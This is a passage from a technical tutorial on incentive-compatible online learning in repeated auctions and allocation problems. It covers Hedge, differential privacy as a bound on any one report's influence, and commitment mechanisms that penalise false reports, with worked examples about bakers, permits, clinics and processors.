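The second version bounds the distance between bids and true values. Huang and colleagues chose it partly because exactly truthful learning in repeated auctions seemed out of reach in 2018. If every bid is within δ of the true value, any sale that would happen at price p under truthful bidding also happens at price p − δ under the actual bids, so the error costs the seller at most δ per sale. If δ is five cents, the seller loses at most $50 over 1,000 crates. For a fixed δ the loss can grow in proportion to T, so the seller must shrink δ as T grows to keep regret sublinear. The guarantee also requires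 a meaningful distance between types, which exists for prices and locations but not for a type such as which of two permits a firm needs.

Komiyama and colleagues point out that exact truthfulness also lets an expert spend her effort on better forecasts, because she has nothing to gain from strategic reporting.

### The other equilibria

NIC makes truth-telling an equilibrium, but the same scheme may have others. Suppose Rosa and Tom both bid $5 every day. Each then pays $4 for every crate and gains $600. The dairy's price never goes below $4, so no plan could earn either of them more. Their bids are therefore also a Nash equilibrium.

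| What both bakers do | Gain per baker | Dairy's revenue | Regret on true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid $10 every day | $105 | $1,790 | $10 |
| Bid $5 every day | $600 | $800 | $1,000 |

A regret bound that assumes truthful reports covers only the first row. Huh and Kandasamy's 2024 bound is an example, since their definition requires sublinear regret "given that agents report their types truthfully".

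For a game with several equilibria, the *price of stability* compares the best equilibrium with the best achievable outcome, and the *price of anarchy* compares the worst equilibrium with that same outcome. In their 2025 paper on pricing, Huh and Kandasamy apply the second idea to learning by defining strategic regret at the worst Nash equilibrium among the buyers. They argue that earlier results for several buyers, including those of Amin and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, may hold only for particular equilibria. Their Sparse Update Mechanism, described in a later section, keeps bids close to true values in every Nash equilibrium.

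The bad equilibria may not arise, because truth-telling is simple. It requires no agreement and no knowledge of the other bidders, and a planner can recommend it openly. But the bakers earn nearly six times as much by both bidding $5 as by telling the truth, and they might well discover this after a few weeks in the same market.

Which kind of truthfulness to require depends largely on whether the agents want what the planner wants. If the council's clinic van stands where the residents' total walking distance is smallest, no other spot is better for all of them. But buyers pay the seller's revenue, so they may all prefer an equilibrium in which they misreport their types.

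A planner that pays for reports can sometimes set the payments so that honesty is also the equilibrium that earns agents the most. Han and colleagues cite a mechanism of this kind by Shnayder and colleagues (2016), for questions whose true answers the planner cannot check. Even with such a mechanism, if everyone labelling a set of pictures swaps "cat" and "dog", their answers agree exactly as often as honest ones would, and no mechanism that starts without knowledge of the answers' distribution can rule this out.

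Penalties for lying also help. Suppose that, as in Huh and Kandasamy's 2024 scheme, an agent who lies always loses more in that round than she could gain from the lie's direct effect on later mechanisms. Suppose too that every mechanism in Π is DSIC and that everyone knows which round is the last. Then honesty is strictly best in the last round, whatever has happened before. Nobody can therefore influence the others' final reports, so honesty is also strictly best in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

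Truth-telling is therefore the only *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, meaning the only one in which every agent's plan remains best after any possible history. Other Nash equilibria may exist, but only through threats that nobody would want to carry out. Rosa and Tom's arrangement is more stable because the dairy has no penalty. They could agree to bid $5 until either of them bids $9 or more, and to bid truthfully afterward. The threat of switching to truthful bidding is credible because truth-telling is a best response to truth-telling.

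This backward argument may not predict how people actually behave. By the same reasoning, two people who play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times would never cooperate, yet laboratory subjects often cooperate until close to the end.

### Groups

NIC rules out a profitable lie by one agent while the others stay truthful, but not a profitable agreement to lie together. If only Rosa switches from her honest bid to $5, she gains nothing, but if Tom switches with her, each gains $495 more. Penalties sized for one agent's influence may be too small for a group, since each member who lies helps lower the price for all of them.

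Guarantees against colluding groups exist under stronger assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* proves an approximate one for auctions in which all winners pay the same price and the seller learns from values drawn independently from a distribution. The section on checking assumptions covers how often bidders collude in practice and how a planner might notice.

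Online NIC is a sensible minimum for a planner who has no distribution over agents' types. It is probably enough when many agents each appear rarely and cannot observe one another. If a few agents meet every day, as Rosa and Tom do, it is worth giving up some exactness for a guarantee that covers every equilibrium.

| Guarantee over all rounds | Assumption about the other agents | Knowledge needed | What is lost |
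|---|---|---|---|
| DSIC | None | Nothing about types | Usually the ability to learn from agents who can react to one another |
| Online NIC | They are truthful; if every mechanism in Π is DSIC, it is enough that they do not react | A bound on long-sightedness α | Any assurance about other equilibria or groups |
| Truthful under independent beliefs | They do not react | The true outcome, after each round | Any use where the planner cannot check reports, as in most sales |
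| BNIC | They are truthful and their types follow D | The distribution D, which agents must also believe | Everything, if D is wrong or does not exist, or if agents learn more than D tells them |
| Small gain from lying | They are truthful, or nearly so | Depends on the scheme | Accuracy of reports, since a large lie may cost nothing |
| Bids close to values in every Nash equilibrium | They play some Nash equilibrium | A bound on buyers' discount factors, and a distance between types | Exact truthfulness, and some revenue in every round |

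## Learning the best rule while limiting the influence of each report

Huh and Kandasamy's 2024 scheme achieves online NIC by combining a learner with a penalty for lying. The learner finds the best rule in Π without letting any one report move its choice far, and the penalty outweighs whatever influence a report still has. Reports must have some influence, because a planner who ignored them all would learn nothing.

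### Choosing the candidates

Every member of Π must be truthful when the planner uses it once. Π must also be finite for the learner, so the planner restricts continuous parameters to a grid.

For a posted price between 0 and 1, the grid is 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. Rounding the best price down to the nearest grid point keeps every buyer who would have bought at the original price and brings in at most 1/m less per sale. Over T rounds, the best grid price therefore earns at most T/m less than the best price overall. For 10,000 rounds, that is 1,000 if m = 10 and 100 if m = 100. Rounding up is riskier because a price slightly above every buyer's value sells nothing. For clinics on a street of length 1, rounding in either direction is safe because moving each clinic to the nearest grid point lengthens nobody's walk by more than 1/(2m).

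For some objectives, rounding the best reserve price either up or down to a grid point can give bad results. Suppose a firm values a permit at 0.47 on days when its plant would do harm of 1, and at 0.48 on days when it would do none. A reserve of 0.475 gives the right result every day, but a reserve of 0.4 lets the plant run on the harmful days, and a reserve of 0.5 stops it on the harmless ones. A finer grid would solve this case, but an adversary who knows the grid can always place two such values between neighbouring points.

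Huh and Kandasamy avoid the problem by putting types on the same grid as prices. A reserve between two grid points then admits the same firms as the grid point above it, so restricting reserves to the grid loses nothing. Firms have to round their reports instead. With m = 10, a baker who values a crate at 0.47 has to report 0.4 or 0.5.

### Scoring every candidate after each round

At the end of round t, the planner has the reports $b_t$ and the objective function $G_t$. For each mechanism π in Π, the planner works out the expected objective that π would have achieved:

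$$F_t(b_t, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi(b_t)}\, G_t(b_t, s).$$

In the dairy's case, these scores are correct only if the baker bids her true value and would have made the same bid under every other candidate. Both conditions hold if she is truthful. The second fails under rules that lead people to bid below their true values. For example, if a winner pays her own bid, a baker may bid just above the minimum price, so her bid under one minimum does not show what she would have bid under another.

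A planner with truthful reports can therefore learn how poorly a rule performs without using it. A seller who posts prices without collecting bids has to try poor prices to learn this, which is why regret on arbitrary values is of order T^(2/3) in that setting but close to √T here.

The planner needs the whole function $G_t$, not only the score of the outcome that occurred. In the permit example, the planner must know how much harm each possible set of winners would have caused, including sets with firms that got no permit. A regulator who measures only actual pollution lacks this information and cannot use the method as it stands.

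### Hedge and its regret

Hedge turns the scores into probabilities. In round t it picks π with probability

$$q_t(\pi) = \frac{\exp\left(\eta\, S_t(\pi)\right)}{\sum_{\pi' \in \Pi} \exp\left(\eta\, S_t(\pi')\right)}, \qquad S_t(\pi) = \sum_{\tau < t} F_\tau(b_\tau, \pi).$$

Hedge always picks uniformly at random when the step size η is 0, and almost always picks the current leader when η is very large.

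When reports are truthful and objectives lie between −1 and 1, Huh and Kandasamy use the standard bound

$$\mathrm{Reg} \le 4\eta T + \frac{\log |\Pi|}{\eta}.$$

A short proof, following the method in Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), tracks the total weight $W_t = \sum_\pi \exp(\eta S_t(\pi))$. Let $\bar F_t$ be Hedge's expected objective in round t, and let η be at most 1.

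1. All scores start at zero, so $W_1 = |\Pi|$.
2. In round t, the total weight grows by the factor $\sum_\pi q_t(\pi) \exp(\eta F_t(b_t, \pi))$. Since $e^x \le 1 + x + x^2$ for $x \le 1$, this factor is at most $1 + \eta \bar F_t + \eta^2$, which is at most $\exp(\eta \bar F_t + \eta^2)$.
3. Multiplying over all rounds gives $W_{T+1} \le |\Pi| \exp(\eta \sum_t \bar F_t + \eta^2 T)$.
4. The best mechanism π* contributes $\exp(\eta S_{T+1}(\pi^*))$ to the total weight, so $W_{T+1}$ is at least that large.
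5. Combining steps 3 and 4, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives $S_{T+1}(\pi^*) - \sum_t \bar F_t \le \eta T + \log|\Pi| / \eta$.

The left side of step 5 is the regret, so the bound holds with slack. No step assumes anything about how the types are generated.

Increasing η lowers one of the two terms and raises the other. A large η makes Hedge overreact to recent rounds, and a small one makes it slow to move away from its uniform starting weights. The bound is smallest at $\eta = \tfrac12\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/T}$, which gives regret of at most $4\sqrt{T \log|\Pi|}$. Other analyses have smaller constants. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets η to $\sqrt{2 \ln K / T}$ for K candidates with losses between 0 and 1. The planner must know T in advance to use either formula.

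The regret bound grows slowly with the number of candidates. Over 10,000 rounds, it is about 619 for 11 prices, 859 for 101 and 1,051 for 1,001. A planner with continuous prices can therefore set m to about √T, so that restricting prices to a grid adds only √T to the regret and the total is of order √(T log T). The incentive argument will require a smaller η than this bound uses, because η also determines how much influence one report has.

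### How far one report can move the choice

Differential privacy is a way to measure this influence. A randomised rule q that maps a list of inputs x to a choice is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two lists x and x′ that differ in one entry, and any set A of possible choices,

$$\Pr[q(x) \in A] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[q(x') \in A].$$

The limit also holds with the two lists swapped, so it restricts both increases and decreases in probability. If ε is 0.1, changing one entry can't raise a probability of 0.30 above 0.332 or lower it below 0.271.

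Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people whose records go into a database. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain that any output should be about as likely with a person's data as without it. The planner needs only this limit on influence, not secrecy, since Huh and Kandasamy allow agents to see every past report. In 2007, McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, noted that people with little effect on an outcome have little reason to lie, whatever their utility functions are. The limit also covers groups but weakens as they grow, since k people acting together can change a probability by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$.

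McSherry and Talwar's paper also introduces the *exponential mechanism*, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to its weight, exp(η × score). If changing one entry alters each candidate's score by at most Δ, it multiplies each weight, and therefore the sum of the weights, by a factor between $e^{-\eta\Delta}$ and $e^{\eta\Delta}$. A candidate's probability is its weight divided by the sum, so it changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta\Delta}$, which makes the mechanism 2ηΔ-private.

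Hedge is an exponential mechanism whose input list has one entry per past round. Changing an entry replaces one term of the score with another, and each term lies between −1 and 1, so Δ = 2 and each Hedge choice is 4η-private. If the objective lies between 0 and 1, as revenue does in the dairy's case, then Δ = 1 and each choice is 2η-private. *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses* (Li and Ye, 2026) states the result for objectives between 0 and 1. Neither guarantee depends on the number of past rounds or the size of Π.

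For example, suppose the dairy is choosing between prices of 0.5 and 1, whose scores so far are 40 and 42, and η is 0.05. Hedge picks the price of 1 with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.05 \times 42}}{e^{0.05 \times 40} + e^{0.05 \times 42}} \approx 0.525.$$

If one past report drops from 1 to 0.5, the price of 0.5 would still have made that sale, so its score stays at 40. The price of 1 would have lost the sale, so its score falls to 41 and its probability falls to about 0.5125. That probability changes by a factor of 1.024, well within the limit of $e^{2\eta} = e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$.

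A rule that always charges the leading price can react much more strongly. If the scores are 41.5 for a price of 0.5 and 42 for a price of 1, the same change lowers the second score to 41, and the dairy switches from 1 to 0.5 with certainty. Under Hedge, the probability of charging 1 falls only from about 0.506 to 0.494.

A buyer can still gain by lying even when each report has little influence. In the example with scores of 40 and 42, lowering the report makes a price of 0.5 more likely by 1.25 percentage points. A buyer who values a crate at 1 gains 0.5 at that price, so the lie is worth about 0.006 to her in each later round, or 0.06 if she cares about ten of them. She loses nothing in the round when she lies, because she would buy at a price of 0.5 with either bid and gains nothing by buying at a price of 1. The penalty is meant to make such lies unprofitable.

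### One choice or the whole sequence

Most work on private online learning sets a stricter standard. *Differentially Private Online Learning* (Jain, Kothari and Thakurta, 2011), for example, applies the definition of differential privacy to the whole sequence of outputs at once. This is harder to achieve because one data point affects every later output.

Suppose, in the example above, that no buyer comes for the next 10,000 days but the dairy still draws a price each morning. The scores stay the same, so a price of 1 comes up on about 5,250 days if the old report was 1 and about 5,125 days if it was 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 50 days. One day's price reveals almost nothing about the report, but someone who knew all the other reports and counted the prices over all 10,000 days could guess it correctly about nine times in ten.

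If each of T choices is 4η-private, basic accounting guarantees only that the whole sequence is 4ηT-private. With 11 candidates, 10,000 rounds and the η that minimises the regret bound, each choice is 0.031-private, but the sequence is guaranteed only to be 310-private, and a factor of $e^{310}$ is too large to be a useful limit. Huh and Kandasamy therefore define a *weak private sequence*, which requires only each choice to be private, not the whole sequence.

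The weaker condition suits the incentive problem because an agent's total expected utility is the sum of her expected utilities in each round. If the other reports and her own later ones stay the same, her expected gain in round 50 depends only on that round's probabilities. Correlation between draws in different rounds matters to someone trying to uncover a secret, but it does not change her total expected utility.

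It also leads to much less regret. With η = 1/(4√T), each Hedge choice is (1/√T)-private and regret is at most √T + 4√T log|Π|. *Tracking the Best Expert Privately* (2025) cites a proof that if a learner's whole sequence of choices is private with ε ≤ 1/√T, the learner cannot achieve sublinear regret against an adversary who reacts to those choices.

If the adversary fixes the sequence in advance, sublinear regret is possible, but the known bounds are worse. *Private Online Prediction from Experts* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound for d candidates of roughly √(T log d) + T^(1/3) log d/ε, under a slightly relaxed definition of privacy. With ε = 1/√T, the second term grows as T^(5/6). When ε is a constant, privacy adds little regret. Li and Ye's regret is then about the square root of the best candidate's total loss, which matches the best possible rate without privacy up to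 logarithmic factors. But a constant ε allows each report too much influence for the purpose here.

Both definitions protect a single entry of the list, so an agent who changes k of her past reports can move one Hedge probability by a factor of up to $e^{4\eta k}$. Jain and colleagues also protect single entries, and cite earlier work showing that no useful learner can protect everything one person contributes over time. Huh and Kandasamy's proof avoids this difficulty by considering an agent's lies one at a time.

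### When one report changes other people's reports

Differential privacy compares two records that differ in one entry, but Huang and colleagues warn that one false bid can also change other buyers' later bids through the prices they face. If the lie changes k entries, the limit on the learner's response loosens from $e^{4\eta}$ to $e^{4\eta k}$.

The dairy example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the scores start at 40 and 42, η = 0.05, and Tom, who values a crate at 1, is the only buyer for the next 30 rounds. Rosa made one of the earlier reports, a truthful 1. The table gives the probability that the dairy charges 1 after Tom's 30 rounds.

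| What happens | Score of price 0.5 | Score of price 1 | Probability of price 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa reported 1, Tom bids 1 | 55 | 72 | 0.70 |
| Rosa reported 0.5, Tom still bids 1 | 55 | 71 | 0.69 |
| Rosa reported 0.5, Tom copies her | 55 | 41 | 0.33 |

In the third row the learner is exactly as insensitive as before, but it has received 31 lower reports instead of one.

Only the first two rows matter for online NIC, because the condition assumes that Tom is truthful whatever has happened. His reports are therefore his types, which the adversary fixed before the first round. Rosa's lie can still change the prices he faces but not his bids, so the record differs only in her own entries.

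Rosa's later reports could still depend on the prices she sees. Huh and Kandasamy deal with this by starting from her last lie. She reports her true type after that, whatever the prices, so correcting the lie changes only one report.

Objectives and types must not react to past outcomes either. If a firm that wins a permit in March builds a plant and then values a permit more highly in April, a rival's false report in March could change the firm's true type in April, and so change a second entry. The model rules this out because the adversary fixes all types and objectives in advance.

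Huang and colleagues cannot use the same answer, because their guarantee allows bids that are only close to the truth, and such bids can still vary with past prices. They therefore use a more elaborate private learner built on a tree of partial sums.

### The cost of computing the scores

Hedge as described must score every candidate in every round. This is easy with one price, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A planner who sets a separate reserve price for each of n firms has (m+1)^n candidates, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰ for 20 firms and m = 10. A computer that evaluated a billion candidates a second would need about 21,000 years to score a single round.

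Having many candidates raises the regret bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the logarithm of their number, and that logarithm is only 48. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is about 2,770. A planner with many parameters may therefore be limited by computing time, but not by data.

Some problems don't require the enumeration. Suppose the harm from permits is a sum of separate amounts for each firm, and any number of firms can have a permit. Then the objective is a sum of terms that each depend on one firm's reserve, so Hedge's weights factor into a product and the planner can draw each reserve independently from its own list of 11. This doesn't work if the harm depends on which firms operate together.

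On a street, a resident who lives between two neighbouring clinics uses one of those two, so the total distance is a sum over neighbouring pairs. For ten clinics and m = 100, the planner can therefore sample from Hedge's distribution by dynamic programming, using a table of about 5,000 pairs instead of listing 10²⁰ placements.

There is no such shortcut in general. Huh and Kandasamy (2025) study *contextual pricing*, in which each sale comes with d numbers describing the item or the buyer, such as the size of the order. The seller's price is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, or zero if that is negative, and the seller competes with the best fixed choice of weights and constant. They prove that no algorithm restricted to such prices can both run in time polynomial in d, T and the length of the data and guarantee regret of at most T^z times a polynomial in d and the data length,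 for any z < 1. This holds even when bids are truthful and each sale is an independent draw from one distribution. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that NP is not contained in BPP, which means that randomised algorithms can't quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

The proof relies on a 2009 result by Guruswami and Raghavendra about classifying examples marked plus or minus with a linear rule. They showed that it is NP-hard to tell data on which some linear rule correctly classifies at least 7/8 of the examples from data on which every linear rule correctly classifies at most 5/8. Huh and Kandasamy turn each example into a sale. A price above ½ earns slightly more than a price below ½ if the example is a plus, and slightly less if it is a minus, so the revenue from a set of weights depends on how well those weights classify the examples. A fast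 seller with low regret would earn measurably more on the first kind of data than any seller could on the second, and could therefore tell the two kinds apart.

The same paper shows that, for any fixed ε, a seller can still have regret of about εT plus a term of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, in time polynomial in T and d. The algorithm runs Hedge over pricing rules built from the descriptions of past sales, but the exponent in its running time grows as 1/ε². At ε = 0.1, a single rule may combine as many as 25,600 past sales, so there are too many candidate rules to list and the algorithm is impractical.

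The hardness result applies to worst-case data and a growing number of features. With three features, 21 possible values for each weight and 21 for the constant, there are 194,481 candidate rules, which an ordinary computer can score after every sale. A planner who can limit the rule to a few parameters can therefore use plain Hedge.

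## Making a false report costly in the round it is made

Hedge keeps the influence of each report small, but the buyer in the previous section could still gain about 0.06 from a lie that did not lower her utility in the round she told it. Huh and Kandasamy counter such gains with a *commitment mechanism*, a rule under which every false report strictly lowers the liar's expected utility in the round it is made. In each round, the planner runs this rule with a small probability λ and otherwise runs the mechanism that Hedge picked.

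The agents know λ and see both rules, but they report before the planner randomly picks which one applies. An agent who knew when the penalty rule applied would tell the truth on those days and lie on the others. Since she has to give one report for both rules, every lie risks the penalty.

### The idea in a single round

Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, devised this combination for a planner who makes one choice from a finite list of alternatives for a large population. One person's report can change the objective, such as average revenue per buyer, by only a small amount.

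With probability 1 − q, the planner draws an alternative with an ε-private exponential mechanism. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε by lying in this draw. With probability q, the planner ignores the objective, draws an alternative at random, and makes each person act as if her report were true. Suppose a government can fund two of three retraining programmes. In the second case, it picks two at random and puts each candidate in whichever of the two she claimed to prefer. A candidate who swapped two programmes in her ranking has a one in three chance of facing that pair and ending up in the one she likes less.

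Let γ be the least that any lie costs under the alternative that punishes it most, and let p be a lower bound on the probability of drawing such an alternative. A lie then costs at least pγ in a penalty draw, so honesty is best whenever

$$q\,p\,\gamma \ge 2\varepsilon.$$

With suitable q and ε, the result falls short of the best possible by an amount of order √(ln n / n) for n people, so the guarantee is weak unless n is large. With five equally likely alternatives and γ = ¼, it allows a shortfall of about 0.09 (on an objective between 0 and 1) for a million people, and about 0.72 for ten thousand. Online learning does not need a large n, because Hedge's step size limits the influence of each report even with only one agent.

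Nissim and colleagues show by example that neither half works alone. Suppose each buyer values a digital good at 0.7 or 1.2, and the seller uses a private mechanism to choose between prices of 0.5 and 1. Buyers can accept either price whatever they reported, so a buyer loses nothing by reporting the low value, as with the dairy's buyer, and doing so is a dominant strategy. If every buyer values the good at 1.2, the seller will probably earn 0.5 per buyer instead of 1.

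Suppose the seller nearly always charges the price that earns the most given the reports, choosing the higher price in a tie, and only occasionally penalizes lying. Each of 100 buyers values the good at 1.2 but could have valued it at 0.01, and the seller can charge 0.01 or 1. If all the buyers report 0.01, each gains 1.19. If one of them told the truth instead, the price would rise to 1, because one sale at 1 earns as much as 100 sales at 0.01, and that buyer would gain only 0.2. An occasional penalty for lying cannot make up the difference of 0.99.

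### Measuring the penalty

Huh and Kandasamy measure the strength of a commitment mechanism π by its *penalty gap*:

$$\beta(\pi) = \min_{i,\;\theta_i,\;b_i \neq \theta_i,\;b_{-i}} \Big[\, U_i(\theta_i, b_{-i}; \theta_i) - U_i(b_i, b_{-i}; \theta_i) \,\Big].$$

The bracketed term is what agent i loses by reporting $b_i$ when her type is $\theta_i$, and β is the smallest such loss over all agents, types, lies and reports by others. If β is positive, truth-telling is strictly better than any lie in that round, whatever the others report. The commitment mechanism need not belong to Π or do well on the planner's objective. A larger β lets the planner run this mechanism less often, and the next section derives how often.

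### A random price

Huh and Kandasamy use a random price for the permit problem. Firms' values lie on the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, ..., 1. The planner draws a price z from a grid twice as fine, with 2m + 1 points. Every firm that reported at least z gets a permit and pays z.

With m = 4, the possible values are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the nine possible prices are spaced 1/8 apart. The table shows the expected gain of a firm whose permit is worth 0.5.

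| Report | Prices at which the firm buys | Expected gain | Loss compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4/72 | 6/72 |
| 0.25 | 0 to 1/4 | 9/72 | 1/72 |
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0 to 1/2 | 10/72 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 to 3/4 | 7/72 | 3/72 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 10/72 |

By reporting 0.25, the firm misses the permit at prices of 3/8 and 1/2. At 1/2 it would have gained nothing anyway, but at 3/8 it would have gained 1/8, and that price comes up with probability 1/9. The expected loss is 1/72. Every other lie costs at least as much, and the same holds for firms with other values, so β = 1/72. In general, β = 1/(2m(2m + 1)). (The conference version of Huh and Kandasamy gives 1/(2m)², or 1/64 here, because it counts eight prices instead of nine.)

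The penalty depends on the prices that fall between possible values. If the planner drew only from 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, a firm whose value is 0.5 would lose nothing by reporting 0.25, because it would miss only the price of 0.5, at which it gains nothing. The planner can raise β to 1/32 by drawing only from the four prices in between, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Any one-step lie then loses the firm 1/8 with probability 1/4.

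This rule assumes that the planner can issue a permit to every firm willing to pay. With one item, the planner can pick one agent at random and offer the item only to her, which divides β by the number of agents. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, do this for a planner who allocates one resource per round under a long-term budget. In occasional rounds, the planner picks one agent and a price between 0 and 1, both uniformly at random, and sells to her only if her report is at least the price.

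### Two clinics side by side

Without payments, the planner can punish a lie by making people use what they claimed to want. Suppose a council places at least two clinics on a street with grid points 0, 1/m, …, 1. Huh and Kandasamy's commitment mechanism picks two neighbouring grid points at random, puts one clinic on the left point and the rest on the right, and admits each resident only to the clinic nearest her *reported* home.

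If a resident reports a home to the right of her real one and the left clinic is placed at her real location, she must walk 1/m to the other clinic instead of using the one at her door. The left clinic is placed there with probability 1/m, so the lie lengthens her walk by at least 1/m² on average. The same argument covers lies to the left, so β is at least 1/m².

On a 5 km street with a grid point every kilometre, there are five possible pairs of neighbouring points. Ben lives at km 3 and reports km 5. If the pair is km 3 and km 4, he walks 1 km instead of none, and if it is km 4 and km 5, he walks 2 km instead of 1. The other three pairs make no difference to him. His lie adds 0.4 km to his walk on average, or 0.08 of the street's length. Reporting km 4 would add half as much, 0.04 of the street's length, which is 1/m² for m = 5.

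Choosing the clinic placements carefully greatly increases the guaranteed penalty for a false report. If a planner draws locations uniformly from all possible placements, the general bound of Nissim and colleagues guarantees a penalty of only about 10⁻²² with ten clinics and m = 100. Using neighbouring clinics guarantees a penalty of 10⁻⁴, however many clinics there are.

This method fails with only one clinic, because every resident prefers access to no access wherever the clinic stands. The council can instead draw one resident at random and put the clinic at her reported home. If she is drawn, she loses 1/m by reporting a home one step away, so β = 1/(nm) for n residents. Drawing a resident also works when the council cannot turn anyone away, but the penalty is much weaker, at 1/5,000 instead of 1/25 for 1,000 residents on the 5 km street. Nissim and colleagues preferred to draw the alternative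 at random because that penalty does not shrink as the population grows.

### Random shares of a computer cluster

In Huh and Kandasamy's third example, n users share k processors. Each needs some number between 1 and k, and has utility 1 if she gets at least that many and 0 otherwise. Users might overstate their needs to be safe, or understate them to be served sooner.

The commitment mechanism picks one user at random and draws a whole number r from 1 to 2k. If r is larger than her reported need, she gets the amount she reported, and the others split the rest equally. If not, she gets nothing and the others split all k processors. The share of a user who is not picked does not depend on her own report.

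Suppose four users share eight processors, and one of them needs three.

- If she reports 3 and the draw picks her, she gets them with probability 13/16.
- If she reports 4, that probability falls to 12/16. The draw picks her a quarter of the time, so the lie costs 1/64.
- If she reports 2, she gets at most two processors, which are useless to her. The lie costs 13/64.

The smallest loss comes from overstating by one processor, so β is at least 1/(2nk), which is 1/64 here. The range of r has to extend past k, because if r could not exceed 8, a user who needed all eight processors would never get them and would lose nothing by understating her need.

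### Why exact penalties need discrete types

All three constructions assume that types are discrete. Suppose instead that a buyer's value v can be any number from 0 to 1 and that the planner draws a price uniformly from the same range. If she reports v − δ, she misses the item at prices between v − δ and v. Her expected loss is

$$\int_{v-\delta}^{v} (v - z)\, dz = \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

Overstating her value by δ costs the buyer as much as understating it by δ, because she then buys at prices up to δ above her value. A lie of 0.25 costs about 0.031, but a lie of 0.01 costs only 0.00005. Since the loss approaches zero as the lie gets smaller, β is zero.

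Yet a small lie can influence the learner as much as a large one. If a buyer values a crate at 0.5 and the dairy is considering a price of 0.5, a report of 0.49 removes a sale at that price from the record, just as a report of 0.3 would.

A better choice of prices cannot solve this. Fix the other agents' reports, let x(b) be the probability that a buyer gets the item when she reports b, and let v and v′ = v + 1/m be neighbouring values. Add the loss of a buyer worth v who reports v′ to the loss of a buyer worth v′ who reports v. The expected payments cancel, leaving

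$$(v' - v)\,\big(x(v') - x(v)\big) = \frac{x(v') - x(v)}{m}.$$

The probability x can rise by at most 1 over the m steps from 0 to 1, so at some step it rises by at most 1/m. The two losses at that step add up to at most 1/m², so one of them is at most 1/(2m²). This limit is 1/32 for m = 4, which the four in-between prices achieve, and 1/20,000 for m = 100.

Fines do not raise this limit. The planner never sees a buyer's true value, so it can only base a fine on the report, and an honest buyer whose true value matches that report would have to pay it too.

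The facility problem has a similar difficulty when homes can be anywhere on the street. Nissim and colleagues place two clinics at a random distance from each other, so that some draws expose large lies and others expose small ones. They show that a lie of size δ makes an agent worse off by at least δ²/(8M), where M is the number of possible distances, provided δ is not too small for the finest of them to detect. Under their private mechanism, the agent can gain at most 2εδ from the lie. As δ shrinks, the guaranteed loss falls faster than the possible gain, so the argument rules out only large lies. Dai and colleagues also have continuous values and obtain reports that are only nearly truthful, and a later section returns to this approach.

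A planner can instead ask agents to round their types to a grid, as in the previous section, but then the penalty gap applies only to agents whose types are on the grid. With the four in-between prices, a firm with value 0.38 should report 0.5, because it would gain by buying at 3/8. If it reports 0.25, it loses only 0.00125, far less than the gap of 1/32 for types on the grid. A coarser grid gives a larger β but makes the reports less precise.

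### Keeping truthful agents willing to take part

A penalty is of little use if it drives honest agents away. A mechanism is *individually rational* if a truthful agent is never worse off participating than staying out. If the commitment mechanism and every mechanism in Π are individually rational, so is any random choice between them.

In all three constructions, a truthful agent is never worse off for taking part. A truthful firm never pays more than its permit is worth. A truthful resident goes to the clinic she would have chosen anyway, so the access rule never harms her. A truthful processor user may get nothing, but she would also get nothing by staying out.

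However, the planner must be able to hold people to their reports. Suppose a firm that values a permit at 0.5 reports 0.75, and the price turns out to be 5/8. If the firm can then refuse to buy, it loses nothing by overstating, though it can still miss out on permits it wants by understating. Nissim and colleagues argue that people are often bound in this way, since they also have to pay taxes and auction bills once the result is known. A planner who sells to strangers may need to take a deposit.

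Huh and Kandasamy take attendance as given, so β does not cover an agent who stays away to influence the learner. In the price lottery, a firm usually loses more by staying away than by lying. A firm that values a permit at 0.25 loses 3/72 by staying away and 1/72 by reporting 0. But a firm that values a permit at 0 today loses nothing by staying away, and it may want a low reserve price tomorrow. A small payment to every firm that attends would fix this without changing β, though it would also attract firms with no interest in a permit.

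### What the planner gives up

If the planner's objective lies between −1 and 1, a round of the commitment mechanism can lower it by at most 2, so the expected loss over T rounds is at most 2λT. The actual loss is often much smaller. With the nine-price lottery, a seller earns 0.5 on average instead of 1 from a truthful buyer who values the item at 1, and about 0.14 instead of 0.5 from one who values it at 0.5.

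In the clinic example, suppose one resident lives at each of the six grid points. Residents would walk 0.67 km on average to clinics at km 1 and km 4, and 1.33 km to clinics at a random pair of neighbouring points. The loss per penalty round is the difference, about 0.13 of the street's length.

The planner loses no data in these rounds, because agents report before the draw and Hedge scores every candidate on those reports whichever rule the planner ran.

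### Problems with no commitment mechanism

Penalties cannot separate some types. Suppose two residents live in the same place, but one minds walking twice as much. If no money is involved, they rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes, the same way. Any rule that made the first strictly prefer reporting "mild" to reporting "severe" would make the second prefer it too, so the second would lie. No commitment mechanism can separate them, so a council that wants to give more weight to people who suffer more needs other information, such as medical evidence. Money can help, because the resident who minds more will pay more for a nearby clinic.

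Nissim and colleagues state the general requirement that every pair of types must have some alternative to which the two would respond differently. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) expresses doubt that their method extends to more general problems, and instead uses payments to make the exponential mechanism itself truthful when the objective is total welfare.

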